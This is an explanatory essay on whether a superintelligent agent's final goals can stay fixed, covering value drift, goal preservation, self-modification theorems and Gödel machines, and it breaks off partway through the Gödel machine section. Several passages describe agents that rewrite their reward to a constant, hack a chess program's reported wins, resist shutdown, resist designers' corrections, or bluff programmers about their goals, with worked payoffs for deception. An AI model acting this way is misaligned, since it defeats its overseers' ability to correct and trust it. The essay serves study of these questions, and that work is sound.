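# Can a superintelligent agent's values be held fixed over very long horizons?

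## What does it mean for an agent's values to stay fixed?

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome, and its values are whatever it treats as worth bringing about. A superintelligent agent would reason and plan far better than any human. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such an agent would keep its original values, and the question gets harder the longer the agent runs. Over a long enough run, it will probably rebuild itself, invent things and leave Earth, and it will meet situations its designers never thought about.

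Suppose designers tell an agent to preserve the ecosystem of one forest. At first it can do roughly what a good ranger service can do, such as watch for fires, keep out foreign beetles, and object to new roads. Some centuries later it can design new species, and later still it can settle other planets. Its instruction hasn't changed. Is the agent still preserving the forest if it replaces the oaks with a tree it designed that no fungus can kill? What if it grows a copy of the whole forest on another planet and stops protecting the original?

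To give such an agent something to calculate with, the designers need a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. They might list the 400 species that live in the forest now, count how many of them have a breeding population inside the boundary in each year, and add up the counts:

U = n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … + n₁₀₀₀

Here n₁ is the count in year one, and the sum stops after a thousand years to keep the arithmetic simple. A future in which all 400 species survive throughout scores 400,000, and one in which 100 of them die out at the start scores 300,000. The agent weights each possible score by its probability and takes the action with the highest average.

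A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake, in this case the survival of the listed species. A subgoal is something it pursues because it serves a final goal, such as firebreaks, a seed bank or money to buy the next valley. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on what highly capable agents would be motivated to do, Bostrom (2012) notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. So an agent's values stay fixed as long as its final goals do, even if its subgoals change every day.

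### Specification, interpretation and conduct

Even for a final goal, "fixed" could describe the goal's specification, its interpretation, or the agent's conduct. The specification is the goal as the agent stores it, here the list of species and the formula. The interpretation is what the agent concludes when it applies the specification to a particular situation, for example that a certain hybrid counts as an oak. Conduct is what the agent then does. In the forest example, each of these can change while the other two stay the same, though people tend to conflate them.

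The specification might include a long clause about what to do if a volcano opens under the forest. Bostrom points out that an agent has a reason to simplify its utility function when some part takes a lot of storage or processing and is unlikely ever to make a difference. If the agent deletes the volcano clause and no volcano ever opens, its stored goal is different, but every verdict and action is the same as it would have been.

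The agent's interpretation of its goal can also shift unnoticed. At first the agent counts a tree as an oak if it descends from oaks, and later if its genome matches. The two readings agree for trees that grew from acorns, so the agent keeps patrolling the same firebreaks. The file that holds its goal hasn't changed either. The readings disagree only once the agent learns to manufacture genomes. It can then replace every oak in the valley with a manufactured one without lowering its score on the genome reading, even though the species would be lost on the ancestry reading.

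An agent's conduct changes more often than its goal or its interpretation of that goal, and a change in conduct is usually the weakest sign that its values have changed. For example, an agent that puts out small fires might start lighting them when the climate dries, because small fires burn off the fuel for large ones. Neither its goal nor its interpretation of the goal has changed.

An overseer could compare the stored goal with a backup copy and watch the agent's conduct for as long as she liked without catching the change in how it reads "oak". The specification is the easiest layer to keep stable. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how long institutions run by AI could last, describes how to protect data from random damage by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. The chance that such damage alters the data falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. But the paper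 also notes that values can still drift when storage is lossless, because a working agent has to keep learning facts and revising its rules of thumb.

*AGI and Lock-in* uses the Bible to illustrate the gap. The text has survived for a very long time, but nobody can use it to determine what its writers would have thought about a moral dilemma created by a new technology, because they did not record their views in enough detail. As a remedy, the paper proposes storing whole minds that future decision-makers could question about new cases. In the terms used here, that means storing an interpreter along with the text.

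The division into layers fits an agent whose goal is an explicit utility function, separate from the rest of its thinking. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that AI systems might turn out this way, but notes that humans, the only example of general intelligence when the paper was published, seem to have values spread across a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. An overseer of such a mind would have no file to compare, and a new experience that changes how the mind interprets its values may change the values themselves.

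### Three grades of surprise

A surprise here is an observation that the agent gave little or no probability, or one that its concepts cannot describe. These observations differ greatly in how they affect a goal.

The mildest case is an improbable event that the agent had considered. Suppose it assigned a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year to the arrival of a beetle that kills oaks, and one spring the beetle arrives. The agent is worse off and must change its plans, but its goal still applies, because its utility function had already assigned a number to this future and the agent had already compared that number with those for other futures.

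An unconsidered possibility is worse. The agent can describe it perfectly well, but neither the agent nor its designers had thought of it before it turned up. The manufactured oak was one example, and the copy of the forest on another planet is another. The formula still gives the copy a score, but it counts only populations inside the boundary, so the score is zero however faithful the copy is. The designers might have wanted that result or been appalled by it. The zero is a by-product of their writing the boundary into the formula when the forest could be in only one place.

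Other discoveries break the concepts in which the goal is stated. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics, understands temperature as the movement of atoms, and has the goal of holding a region of space at a certain temperature. If the agent adopts a quantum model of the world, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The forest agent would be in the same position if designed organisms came to trade genes so freely that its best model of biology no longer included species. Its formula depends on a count of species, so it would have nothing to count. The formula still gives a number for an unconsidered possibility, though perhaps a silly one, but after a concept-breaking discovery it gives none until the agent translates its goal. De Blanc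 calls this an ontological crisis.

In principle, an agent could avoid unconsidered possibilities by giving some probability to every way the world might be and working out in advance what each would be worth. No physical agent has enough computing power to do that. Theorists use the term "bounded rationality" for limits like this on computing power, knowledge or accuracy. A superintelligence has such limits too, though they are much less restrictive.

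### Why exploring brings the worse kinds

Even an agent with such a local goal may expand far beyond its home and so meet more surprises. Bostrom argues that better technology and more resources help with almost any final goal, so a very capable agent will tend to seek both. He argues that an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet, would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond it. It could use them to build computers that work out better ways to run the region, and to put up stronger defences around it. He suggests it could do this gathering with von Neumann probes, self-replicating spacecraft that need only one successful launch to begin spreading. The forest agent also faces the expansion of the Sun, which will end life on Earth in a few billion years.

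A search through possible designs tends to turn up possibilities that the agent has never considered. A stretch of DNA just 1,000 letters long can take about 10⁶⁰² forms, and no agent can have formed a view on more than a tiny fraction of them. The search also favors designs that score unusually well, and unusual designs are the ones least like the cases the designers had in mind when they wrote the goal. It may be unclear, for example, whether a heavily redesigned oak still counts as an oak. Design work can also change the agent's concepts, since an engineer who wants stranger materials or organisms needs a deeper model of physics or biology, and that model may drop the old categories. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence might use physical phenomena that nobody has discovered yet. If the agent redesigns its own mind, it may start to think in terms that its earlier versions lacked.

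Exploring physical space has much the same result as exploring designs, except that the agent finds new things it had no part in choosing instead of making them. These might include other chemistries, living things that fit no earthly category, or other civilisations. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred of its roughly 13 billion years, so its claims about the next trillion are modest. Travel between stars also requires technology that does not exist yet, so an agent has to explore designs before it can explore space.

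Bostrom mentions that a dominant agent unsure of its own stability might choose not to develop technologies that threaten it. But *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a civilisation which stops technological progress too early may never leave Earth.

### Value drift and learning

If the agent changes in response to all this, some of the changes will be improvements and some will be losses, and it needs a way to tell them apart. Value drift is a change in final goals that the agent's earlier self would reject even if it knew what the later self knows. The condition about knowledge matters because the earlier self may object to a change only because it lacks information. The early forest agent might object to its successor lighting fires, but if it knew about the drier climate and the build-up of dead wood, it would light them too, so the successor has learned better means. It would be drift if the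 later agent, after centuries of using satellite images to judge the forest's health, came to care about how green the forest looks from orbit and started to replace rare mosses with something brighter. No fact about mosses or satellites would persuade the early agent to accept that change.

Under this definition, some changes of final goal are not drift. Bostrom describes people who decide to have a child expecting that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even though they may not like children at the time. They gain a new final goal, but they foresaw it and agreed to it. The change may also be smaller than it seems. Bostrom adds that such a person may have had a deeper final value all along, that of becoming someone who cares about another in this way.

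The test is hard to apply when the goal has to cover something new. Even a fully informed early agent may be unable to say whether a forest of manufactured oaks is still the forest, because its goal never settled whether ancestry or genome makes something an oak. The later agent must pick one anyway. It would be odd to call that choice a discovery about means, or a betrayal of an original goal that never settled the question.

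The earlier self's answer may also depend on how it is informed. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes something close to a working version of the test, in which an institution facing a novel case starts up a fresh copy of an AI system with the original values, tells it what it needs to know and asks for its judgment. To keep the way a copy is briefed from deciding the outcome, the institution would brief several copies differently and have them discuss the case. The proposal is sensible, but *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that copies with different experiences might disagree in ways they cannot resolve. In that case, there is no single answer to what the earlier self would say if it knew.

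It also matters which earlier version of the agent we ask. Suppose the forest agent replaces one of its 400 original species every century with a slightly better designed equivalent, and the version from the century before, fully informed, approves each time. After 40,000 years none of the original species is left, and the original agent might be horrified by the overall change, even though each previous version approved. For "fixed" to mean anything over a long period, the comparison has to be with the original agent.

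### How long is long?

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Measurements of real systems are at the other end of the scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reports a "time horizon" for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. In May 2026 the longest horizon that METR could measure was "at least 16 hours". The figure is vague because the test had few long tasks left. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,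 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the update, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer.

The time horizon measures whether a model can finish a job, so even a million-year horizon would not show whether the model would still want the same things after finishing a billion of them. Extrapolating the trend also does not prove that models will reach such a horizon. A million years is about 550 million times sixteen hours, or 29 doublings, which would take under ten years at one doubling every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. But equal multiples are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than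 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

*AGI and Lock-in* makes its claim about millions of years for institutions built from many AI systems of roughly human ability. These systems can test one another, outvote a member that has drifted, and reset it to an earlier state. A single superintelligence that rewrites its own mind has no other systems to check it in this way unless it chooses to make them, so extending the claim to that case requires a further argument.

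## Would a rational agent choose to keep its goals?

The usual argument for trusting a single superintelligence to check itself is that it would want to keep its goals. An agent that cares about a forest can work out that the forest will fare worse if its future self stops caring, so it has a reason to protect that goal even when nobody is watching. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the best-known version is Bostrom's from 2012, which he called "goal-content integrity". A plainer term is goal preservation, which means that an agent acts to keep its present final goals in its future self or its successors.

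The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. The agent is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has the goal later on.
3. The agent can foresee which actions would change its goals.
4. The agent chooses between actions by how well they serve the goals it has now.

It follows that the agent has a reason to leave its final goals alone and to stop anyone else from altering them. The argument doesn't depend on what the goal is, so Bostrom can apply it to minds quite unlike ours. He pairs it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on one island. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A superintelligent agent whose goal was to count sand might see no point in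 kindness, but it would predict that it would count fewer grains if it stopped caring about sand.

Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more basic than the reason to survive. Software can copy itself and move between machines, so the forest loses little if the forest agent's current copy shuts down while another copy with the same goal carries on. The forest may lose everything, though, if the current copy carries on with a different goal.

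Premise 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks. The forest agent's formula stops after a thousand years, a period its designers might have chosen because it seemed like forever. From year 1,001, nothing the agent does can change its score, so it has no reason to keep the goal.

When an agent has several goals, the argument for keeping them works much better for the whole utility function than for any one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying alive can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The same could be true of keeping a goal. If the forest agent also valued quiet, keeping that goal would interfere with its species goal by ruling out chainsaws. But the utility function already includes the trade-off between species and quiet, so a future self with the same function will make that trade-off as the present self would wish.

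### The exceptions

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose. Two of them, the resources needed to store goals and final goals about one's own goals, came up earlier. The other two involve other agents.

One exception is social signalling. An agent may miss out on good deals because its partners don't trust it to keep its side of the bargain. If they can inspect its goals, it can adopt honouring past commitments as a final goal and let them check the change. The other exception arises when somebody else simply cares what the agent's goals are. The agent might then change them to please or frustrate that party.

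In a footnote, Bostrom also considers agents that follow evidential decision theory. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world, including about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might adopt a goal of helping its distant counterparts, because that would be evidence that they had adopted a goal of helping it. He notes that the agent might get the same result without changing its goals, by always acting as if it had the altruistic one.

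In each case the agent changes its goal because its present goals favour the change. The exceptions therefore rest on premise 4, just as the rule does. They also limit what the argument can predict, since an agent with a reason to keep its goals may have a stronger reason to change them.

### When each action also picks the next goal

The argument assumes that keeping a goal "promotes" it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that reasoning like Bostrom's needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give one such account by modelling an agent that maximises expected utility and examining what it does when it can rewrite itself.

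In their model, the agent acts at each time step and then receives an observation. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of utility function for the next step. The agent can keep its current function or switch to any other available one, without penalty. The model deliberately gives the agent more freedom than any real machine has, because if an agent with unlimited power to rewrite its goals declines to use it, an agent with less power should be safe too.

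The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. The agent adds up the scores, with later steps counting for less:

V = s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

Here s₁ is the score at the first step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later steps. With γ = 0.9, a perfect score at every step adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

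Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its designers want it to play well, so they reward it for legal moves and wins. The agent finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives the top score whatever happens. Should it type the command?

Suppose honest play earns 0.6 a step, or 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 in total. After the rewrite, the new function returns 1 at every step, or 10 in total. But every move now scores the same, so the agent has no reason to play well. Suppose it idles, which the old function would score at 0.1 a step, or 1 in total. Since rewriting doesn't use up a move in the model, the agent can make one last honest move at the step when it changes itself.

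Whether the agent would choose to keep its goals depends on how it values a future in which it has changed. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic.

| Agent | Judges future steps by | Expects its future actions to follow | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have by then | either its present plan or its changed self | 6 | 10 |
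| Ignorant | its present function | its present plan | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present function | its changed self | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function to give everything the highest score. Theorem 14 in the paper proves that this is an optimal choice for such an agent, whatever has happened before. Better foresight wouldn't change the agent's choice, because even if it predicts exactly how lazy it will become, it will judge the lazy steps by the new function, which gives them the highest score.

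The ignorant agent is indifferent between the options. It judges the future by the right function but predicts that it will go on playing honest chess after the rewrite, so it values both options at 6. Theorem 15 proves this indifference in general. An agent that doesn't see how a change would affect its later behaviour might accidentally damage its own circuits or pick a terrible goal. Everitt and colleagues expect this flaw in agents whose designers treat them as separate from the world they act on.

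The realistic agent foresees that it would idle after rewriting its utility function, and it judges that idling by its current utility function. Rewriting is worth 0.6 for the last real move plus 0.9 × 1 for the idling that follows, for a total of 1.5. This is less than the value of continuing to play chess, so the agent keeps playing.

Theorem 16 generalises the realistic case. If the agent's first policy (its complete rule for what to do after any history) is optimal by this standard, then every version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original function. To prove this, suppose today's version is optimal by the original function and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. In the model, every observation has some chance of occurring, so choosing that successor gives a lower expected total than staying the same. An optimal agent therefore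 rejects it. Whichever successor the agent does choose faces the same decision at the next step, so the same argument applies again.

Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is essentially harmless, even when the agent breaks ties at random. The agent may still replace its code with something that runs faster and makes equally good choices. The designers don't have to forbid self-modification or write a list of permitted changes, which would be hard to get right.

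The theorems show how much goal preservation depends on the last two premises. An agent without premise 3 (foresight) is the ignorant agent, and one without premise 4 (judging by present goals) is the hedonistic agent. Neither flaw requires low intelligence. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have a model of the world that includes its own self-modification and still optimise the ignorant value function, if its designers gave it that function.

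### What the theorem assumes

The proof holds for a perfect optimiser. If a successor would make a mistake only after a one-in-a-million observation, and that mistake would lose 5 points, an agent that chooses this successor loses 0.000005 points on average. A perfect optimiser would notice the loss and reject the successor, but an agent with limited computing power might not.

The agent also has a complete list of possible observations and gives each some probability. Since its utility function is defined directly over actions and observations, it never has to decide whether a manufactured oak is an oak. The theorem therefore covers improbable events but doesn't cover discoveries that make it unclear how the agent's concepts apply.

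The model also assumes that the agent's choice of utility function affects its utility and observations only through its later actions. This rules out all of Bostrom's exceptions. An agent with preferences about its own goals has a utility that depends directly on the function it picks. A trading partner who inspects the agent's goals responds to the function itself, and the model leaves out the resources needed to store a utility function. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and think it reasonable if nothing outside the agent can access its internals. It is a large assumption for an agent that lives among others who can read its code.

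Keeping the function also doesn't guarantee that the designers get what they meant. A realistic chess agent will keep its function, "maximise the reward I observe", but it might hack the chess program to report a win after every move. Everitt and colleagues say their result doesn't rule this out. If the designers wrote the wrong function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it resists "return 1".

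The discount factor may be the most awkward part of the model for very long horizons. With γ = 0.9, a change of goal that takes effect after step 100 can lose the agent at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ ÷ 0.1, or about 0.00027 points out of a possible 10. In the model this doesn't matter, because a bad rewrite never brings any benefit, so even a tiny loss is enough for the agent to reject it. Outside the model, someone might offer the agent 0.001 points today in return for control of its goals from step 101 onwards. Judging by its current goals, even a perfectly rational and fully realistic agent should accept. To give the millionth year even half the weight of the first, an agent needs a yearly discount factor of about 0.9999993.

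### Would it end up doing nothing?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Omohundro and Bostrom. He argues that any superintelligence humans design will eventually rewrite its utility function to a constant and become inert. In his view, protective mechanisms won't prevent this, because a superintelligence can by definition get around anything its human designers thought of.

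Menezes uses the example of a sliding-blocks puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one gap to put them in order. The agent scores 100 points if the tiles are in order and loses one point for each step. From the starting position, it can solve the puzzle in two moves and score 98. Menezes then adds another possible move, which changes the scoring function to return infinity for every arrangement. No solution can beat infinity, so he concludes that the agent will make that move and leave the tiles where they are.

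The comparison between 98 and infinity mixes two utility functions, since the 98 comes from the original and the infinity from its replacement. Under the original function, an agent that spends one step on the rewrite and leaves the tiles in disorder scores −1. In the chess example, Menezes compares 6 with 10, whereas a realistic agent compares 6 with 1.5. Theorem 14 supports his conclusion for hedonistic agents, such as the one he describes. But he presents the rewrite as always the optimal move for any intelligent system with a utility function, and Theorem 16 is a counterexample.

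Menezes's claim about protective mechanisms is better supported. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any change it likes. Their realistic agent keeps its goal because it doesn't want to change it, so designers who got the value function right would need no barrier, but they might not get it right. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic flaw with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, and they note that many AI systems are based on it.

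A hedonistic agent might not become inert. Suppose it has rewritten itself, expects someone to switch it off after five steps, and counts every step after that as zero. Its total falls from 10 to about 4.1, so it could gain nearly 6 points by preventing the shutdown, and it has no other goal that would give it a reason not to. Everitt and colleagues call this a survival agent and regard it as the worst outcome of hedonistic self-modification. They also describe a milder version that is indifferent to being turned off, but leave open which conditions would produce each one. Menezes expects a survival drive only in systems that evolve by something like natural selection, though he adds that a designed superintelligence might start such a process before it learns to rewrite itself.

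### Changing goals for strategic gain

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) accept that a rational agent judges a change to its utility function by its present one, but argue that it may still make the change. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities like a human's.) They develop Omohundro's own remark that an agent might add a term to its utility function that values revenge even when revenge would set back its other goals, and show the term to an opponent to make an attack less likely.

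The paper opens with a story about an AGI that cares only about making paperclips. Its programmers grow nervous and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but it knows it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this too. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. Later it adds human flourishing and a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail.

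If a new behaviour serves the old goal better, it seems the agent could adopt the behaviour and keep the goal. Miller and colleagues answer this objection with the example of a villain who has a gun and a brain scanner. He threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless your utility function changes. Good behaviour alone won't satisfy him, because he is using the scanner to check the function itself.

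Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with its original function is worth 6 if it keeps running, but the programmers will switch it off at once with 80% probability. Keeping the function is then worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the agent gives half the weight to the programmers' goals, they leave it running and it achieves 3 by the original function, so it should change. It could also pretend to change, as the AGI in the story considers doing. A bluff that fails with probability p is worth 6 × (1 − p), which is more than 3 whenever p is below one half. The agent therefore keeps its goals if it can deceive well, but has to change them in earnest if the programmers can read its code and detect the bluff.

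Once an agent has sincerely changed its goal, the ordinary argument for goal preservation applies to the new one. The AGI in the story worries that its earlier self may have planted a mechanism to restore the old goal, and uses a good deal of computing power to search for it. So even if the threat that prompted the change disappears, the original goal doesn't come back.

How much this matters depends on how powerful the agent is relative to those around it. Miller and colleagues distinguish three cases. An agent far more powerful than any other has no reason of this sort to change. An agent that must worry about a few strong neighbours will probably make some changes. An agent in fierce competition with many equals may, on certain plausible conditions, abandon nearly all of its original utility function in favour of one that helps it survive. If it gave up one per cent of the remaining weight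 on its original goal in each round of bargaining, about 5 per cent of the original weight would be left after 300 rounds.

A superintelligence could pass through more than one of these situations. Early on, while humans can still switch it off, it may make concessions that it would never make later. If it comes to dominate Earth, its goals may stop changing. If it then spreads through space and meets others like itself, it could start bargaining again. These changes need not be value drift as defined earlier, because the original agent might have agreed to them. For example, it would prefer a bargain that preserved only 5 per cent of what it valued if refusing meant extinction.

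### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to a different part of Bostrom's argument. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom can use only means-rationality, since he wants his argument to apply to agents with any goal, however pointless. They claim that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because dropping a goal isn't in itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

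Suppose a scheduled update tonight will replace the forest agent's goal with counting clouds. The agent could cancel the update but doesn't. Tomorrow the beetles arrive and eat the oaks while the agent counts clouds. On this view, the agent never acts irrationally, because it never fails at a goal it still has. No oaks have died today, and by tomorrow saving them is no longer its goal.

The natural reply is that the agent makes its mistake tonight, when it lets the update run. It still wants the oaks to survive tomorrow, and cancelling the update is a necessary means to that. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational to throw away something you'll need later, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after the agent has stopped having the goal.

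The exception is hard to accept for an agent that cares about future outcomes. An agent is means-irrational when it fails to take the means to its ends, and it can fail in this way before any outcome arrives. If it let lightning burn out its motors tonight, knowing that the beetles were coming, we would call that bad planning. Letting the lightning erase its goal instead seems to be the same mistake, because the oaks die either way and the agent's current utility function counts living oaks whether or not the agent will still care about them.

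If the function did contain that clause, the result would depend on the details. The agent in the earlier example earns 0.6 a step, for a total of 6, of which 5.4 comes from later steps. If it earns points only while it has the goal, dropping the goal forfeits the 5.4, so it will keep the goal, as before. If it instead loses points for each failure while it has the goal, dropping the goal prevents all future losses, so it will drop it. It is neutral only if something compensates it for exactly what it gives up. To be indifferent between keeping and dropping its goal, an agent needs a rather special utility function, which designers would have to build on purpose.

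Still, Southan and colleagues' claim is about what rationality forbids, and such an agent would not be irrational. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom says this man could plan impeccably for what he does care about. By the same reasoning, an agent that cares about the forest only while it has that goal could also be superintelligent. This counts against the view that rationality requires every possible mind to preserve its goals, though Bostrom doesn't need that view, since his claim is about many agents in many situations.

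In an online discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that its target is narrow. There may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. One commenter suggested that people will probably build AIs that protect their own preferences, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it applies to fewer kinds of mind than Omohundro and Bostrom were considering.

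In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose basic desires are chosen at random, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires. This doesn't mean that every such agent must preserve its desires, but it is enough to predict that most would tend to.

### A goal that changes as the agent learns

In the cases discussed so far, the agent deliberately changes its goal or refuses to. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an agent's goal may also change as its understanding of the world develops. He opposes what he calls the "finality argument". In its simplest form, the argument is that only a higher goal could justify an agent in changing its final goal, and by definition there is no higher goal, so the agent will never change it.

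Bostrom's exceptions show why that version is too strong. The paperclip maker in Miller and colleagues' story changes its final goal without appealing to any higher goal, because the change leads to more paperclips. But Totschnig's main objection would also apply to the weaker version.

Totschnig first considers two objections to the finality argument that he thinks fall short. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, as when someone gives up a political cause for family life, so a machine could too. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left humans with a jumble of instincts and social influences, and that most people never had a single final goal to change. Totschnig thinks this is right in some cases but not all. The second objection is that an intelligent being should notice when its goal has become absurd, such as turning the universe into paperclips. The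 defenders answer that a machine needn't share our sense of the absurd, and Totschnig grants that this reply also has some merit.

The objection he considers decisive is that an agent understands its goal through its beliefs about the world, so as those beliefs develop, its understanding of the goal will probably develop too. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which a superintelligence has used up all the paper in the world, and everyone who might have used a paperclip, to make more paperclips. It goes on producing bent wires that nobody could ever use. The original instruction doesn't settle whether these are still paperclips, and the agent's answer depends on whether it thinks of a paperclip as a shape or as a tool.

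In the terms used earlier, the interpretation changes while the specification stays the same. Defenders can fairly say that their argument was about agents choosing to alter their goals, and that nobody chooses anything here. But then the argument proves less than people often want it to, because it gives the agent a reason to protect "make paperclips" from tampering without establishing which reading of those words to protect.

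The agent could also try to protect its interpretation of its goal. Before learning anything new, it might commit to defining a paperclip as a bent wire of a certain shape. This would help with questions it had already thought of. But if it had cared about the shape only because it made paperclips useful to people, the definition would also rule out improvements the agent might later have welcomed. And to know which words to define precisely, the agent would have to anticipate discoveries it hasn't made.

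Totschnig also claims that an agent's understanding of the world affects whether it considers a goal valid. This is more controversial because it directly conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. On Bostrom's view, an agent could understand everything about paperclips and people and still want paperclips just as much. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, but he thinks an agent could have superb instrumental reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. If he is right, learning more wouldn't necessarily weaken the goal, though it might in some agents, depending on how their motives connect to their beliefs. Neither philosopher shows how common those agents would be.

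### Does an agent need a fixed outermost goal?

All of this depends on the agent having a final goal that ranks above its other motives. It isn't clear why an AGI should have one. People don't obviously have one, and they function reasonably well while wanting several things and reconsidering them.

Totschnig reports the standard answer that a system without a well-defined final goal would either do nothing or act arbitrarily. That seems hasty. A system with a handful of competing drives and some habit for settling conflicts between them will do plenty, and for reasons, though it won't always settle the conflicts the same way.

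Miller and colleagues give a more careful answer, citing the theorem from economics that any rational agent has preferences which a utility function can represent. But the theorem only concerns preferences at one time. An agent could have consistent preferences on Monday and different but equally consistent preferences on Tuesday, with a different utility function representing each set. Showing that the two functions must match requires something like the goal-preservation argument, so the theorem cannot replace that argument.

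A fixed utility function is also easy to find if it can contain anything. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the standard setting without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function. One such function gives the maximum score when the agent's latest action follows the policy, and zero otherwise. An agent that tends forests on even days and counts clouds on odd days maximises a function of this kind perfectly. Every agent with a settled policy therefore has a fixed outermost goal in this sense, so saying that an agent has one doesn't help predict what it will do. The claim is informative only when the goal is simpler than a list of everything the agent does and concerns something outside the agent, such as oaks.

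The same flexibility lets defenders redescribe an agent that revises its values, such as one that tries to learn what its designers value. If the agent changes its goals according to some rule, they can call the rule its final goal and treat the goals it changes as subgoals. This description is often useful because it shows what the agent would try to protect. But it works only if the agent has a stable rule and chooses actions in order to follow it. For example, someone whose tastes change with the company they keep is not pursuing that change as a final goal.

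So an AGI might well have no fixed outermost goal, but it may not stay that way for long. Suppose that its dominant drive changes now and then, and that most of these drives give it no reason to control which drives come next. Eventually it may acquire a drive that concerns the distant future, which would give it a strong reason to stop the changes. If one new drive in fifty were like this, and the agent could always entrench such a drive, the chance that it had locked one in would be about 64% after fifty changes and 98% after two hundred. The real rate is unknown, and the agent might be unable to stop the changes. But the process runs mostly in one direction, since a drive that the agent protects tends to stay. If the agent does settle, it will keep the first such drive that arose, which need not be one its designers gave it.

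## Can an agent keep its goals while it redesigns itself?

An agent that wants to keep its goal can still lose it by accident. Suppose the forest agent plans to replace its planning software with something ten times faster. It has good reason to make sure the new version still cares about the 400 species, but a mistake anywhere in the new code could change what that version does with its list. The new version will face the same problem when it designs its own replacement. So the agent needs a way to check a design before handing over control, and the check has to be reliable enough to use many times.

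### Proof before every rewrite

The strictest check would be a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world in some ordinary and perhaps rather poor way, while the other searches for proofs. The searcher works from axioms, which are statements it takes for granted. They describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. The searcher goes through possible rewrites and possible proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

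u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching)

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher. Because u is its present utility function, the machine judges the rewrite by its present goals, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does.

A proof that rewriting now is worth more than searching further already accounts for larger improvements the machine might find later, because the value of searching further includes the chance of finding them. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, provided the machine's axioms are consistent. The machine doesn't have to calculate either value, only prove which is higher. He suggests it might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

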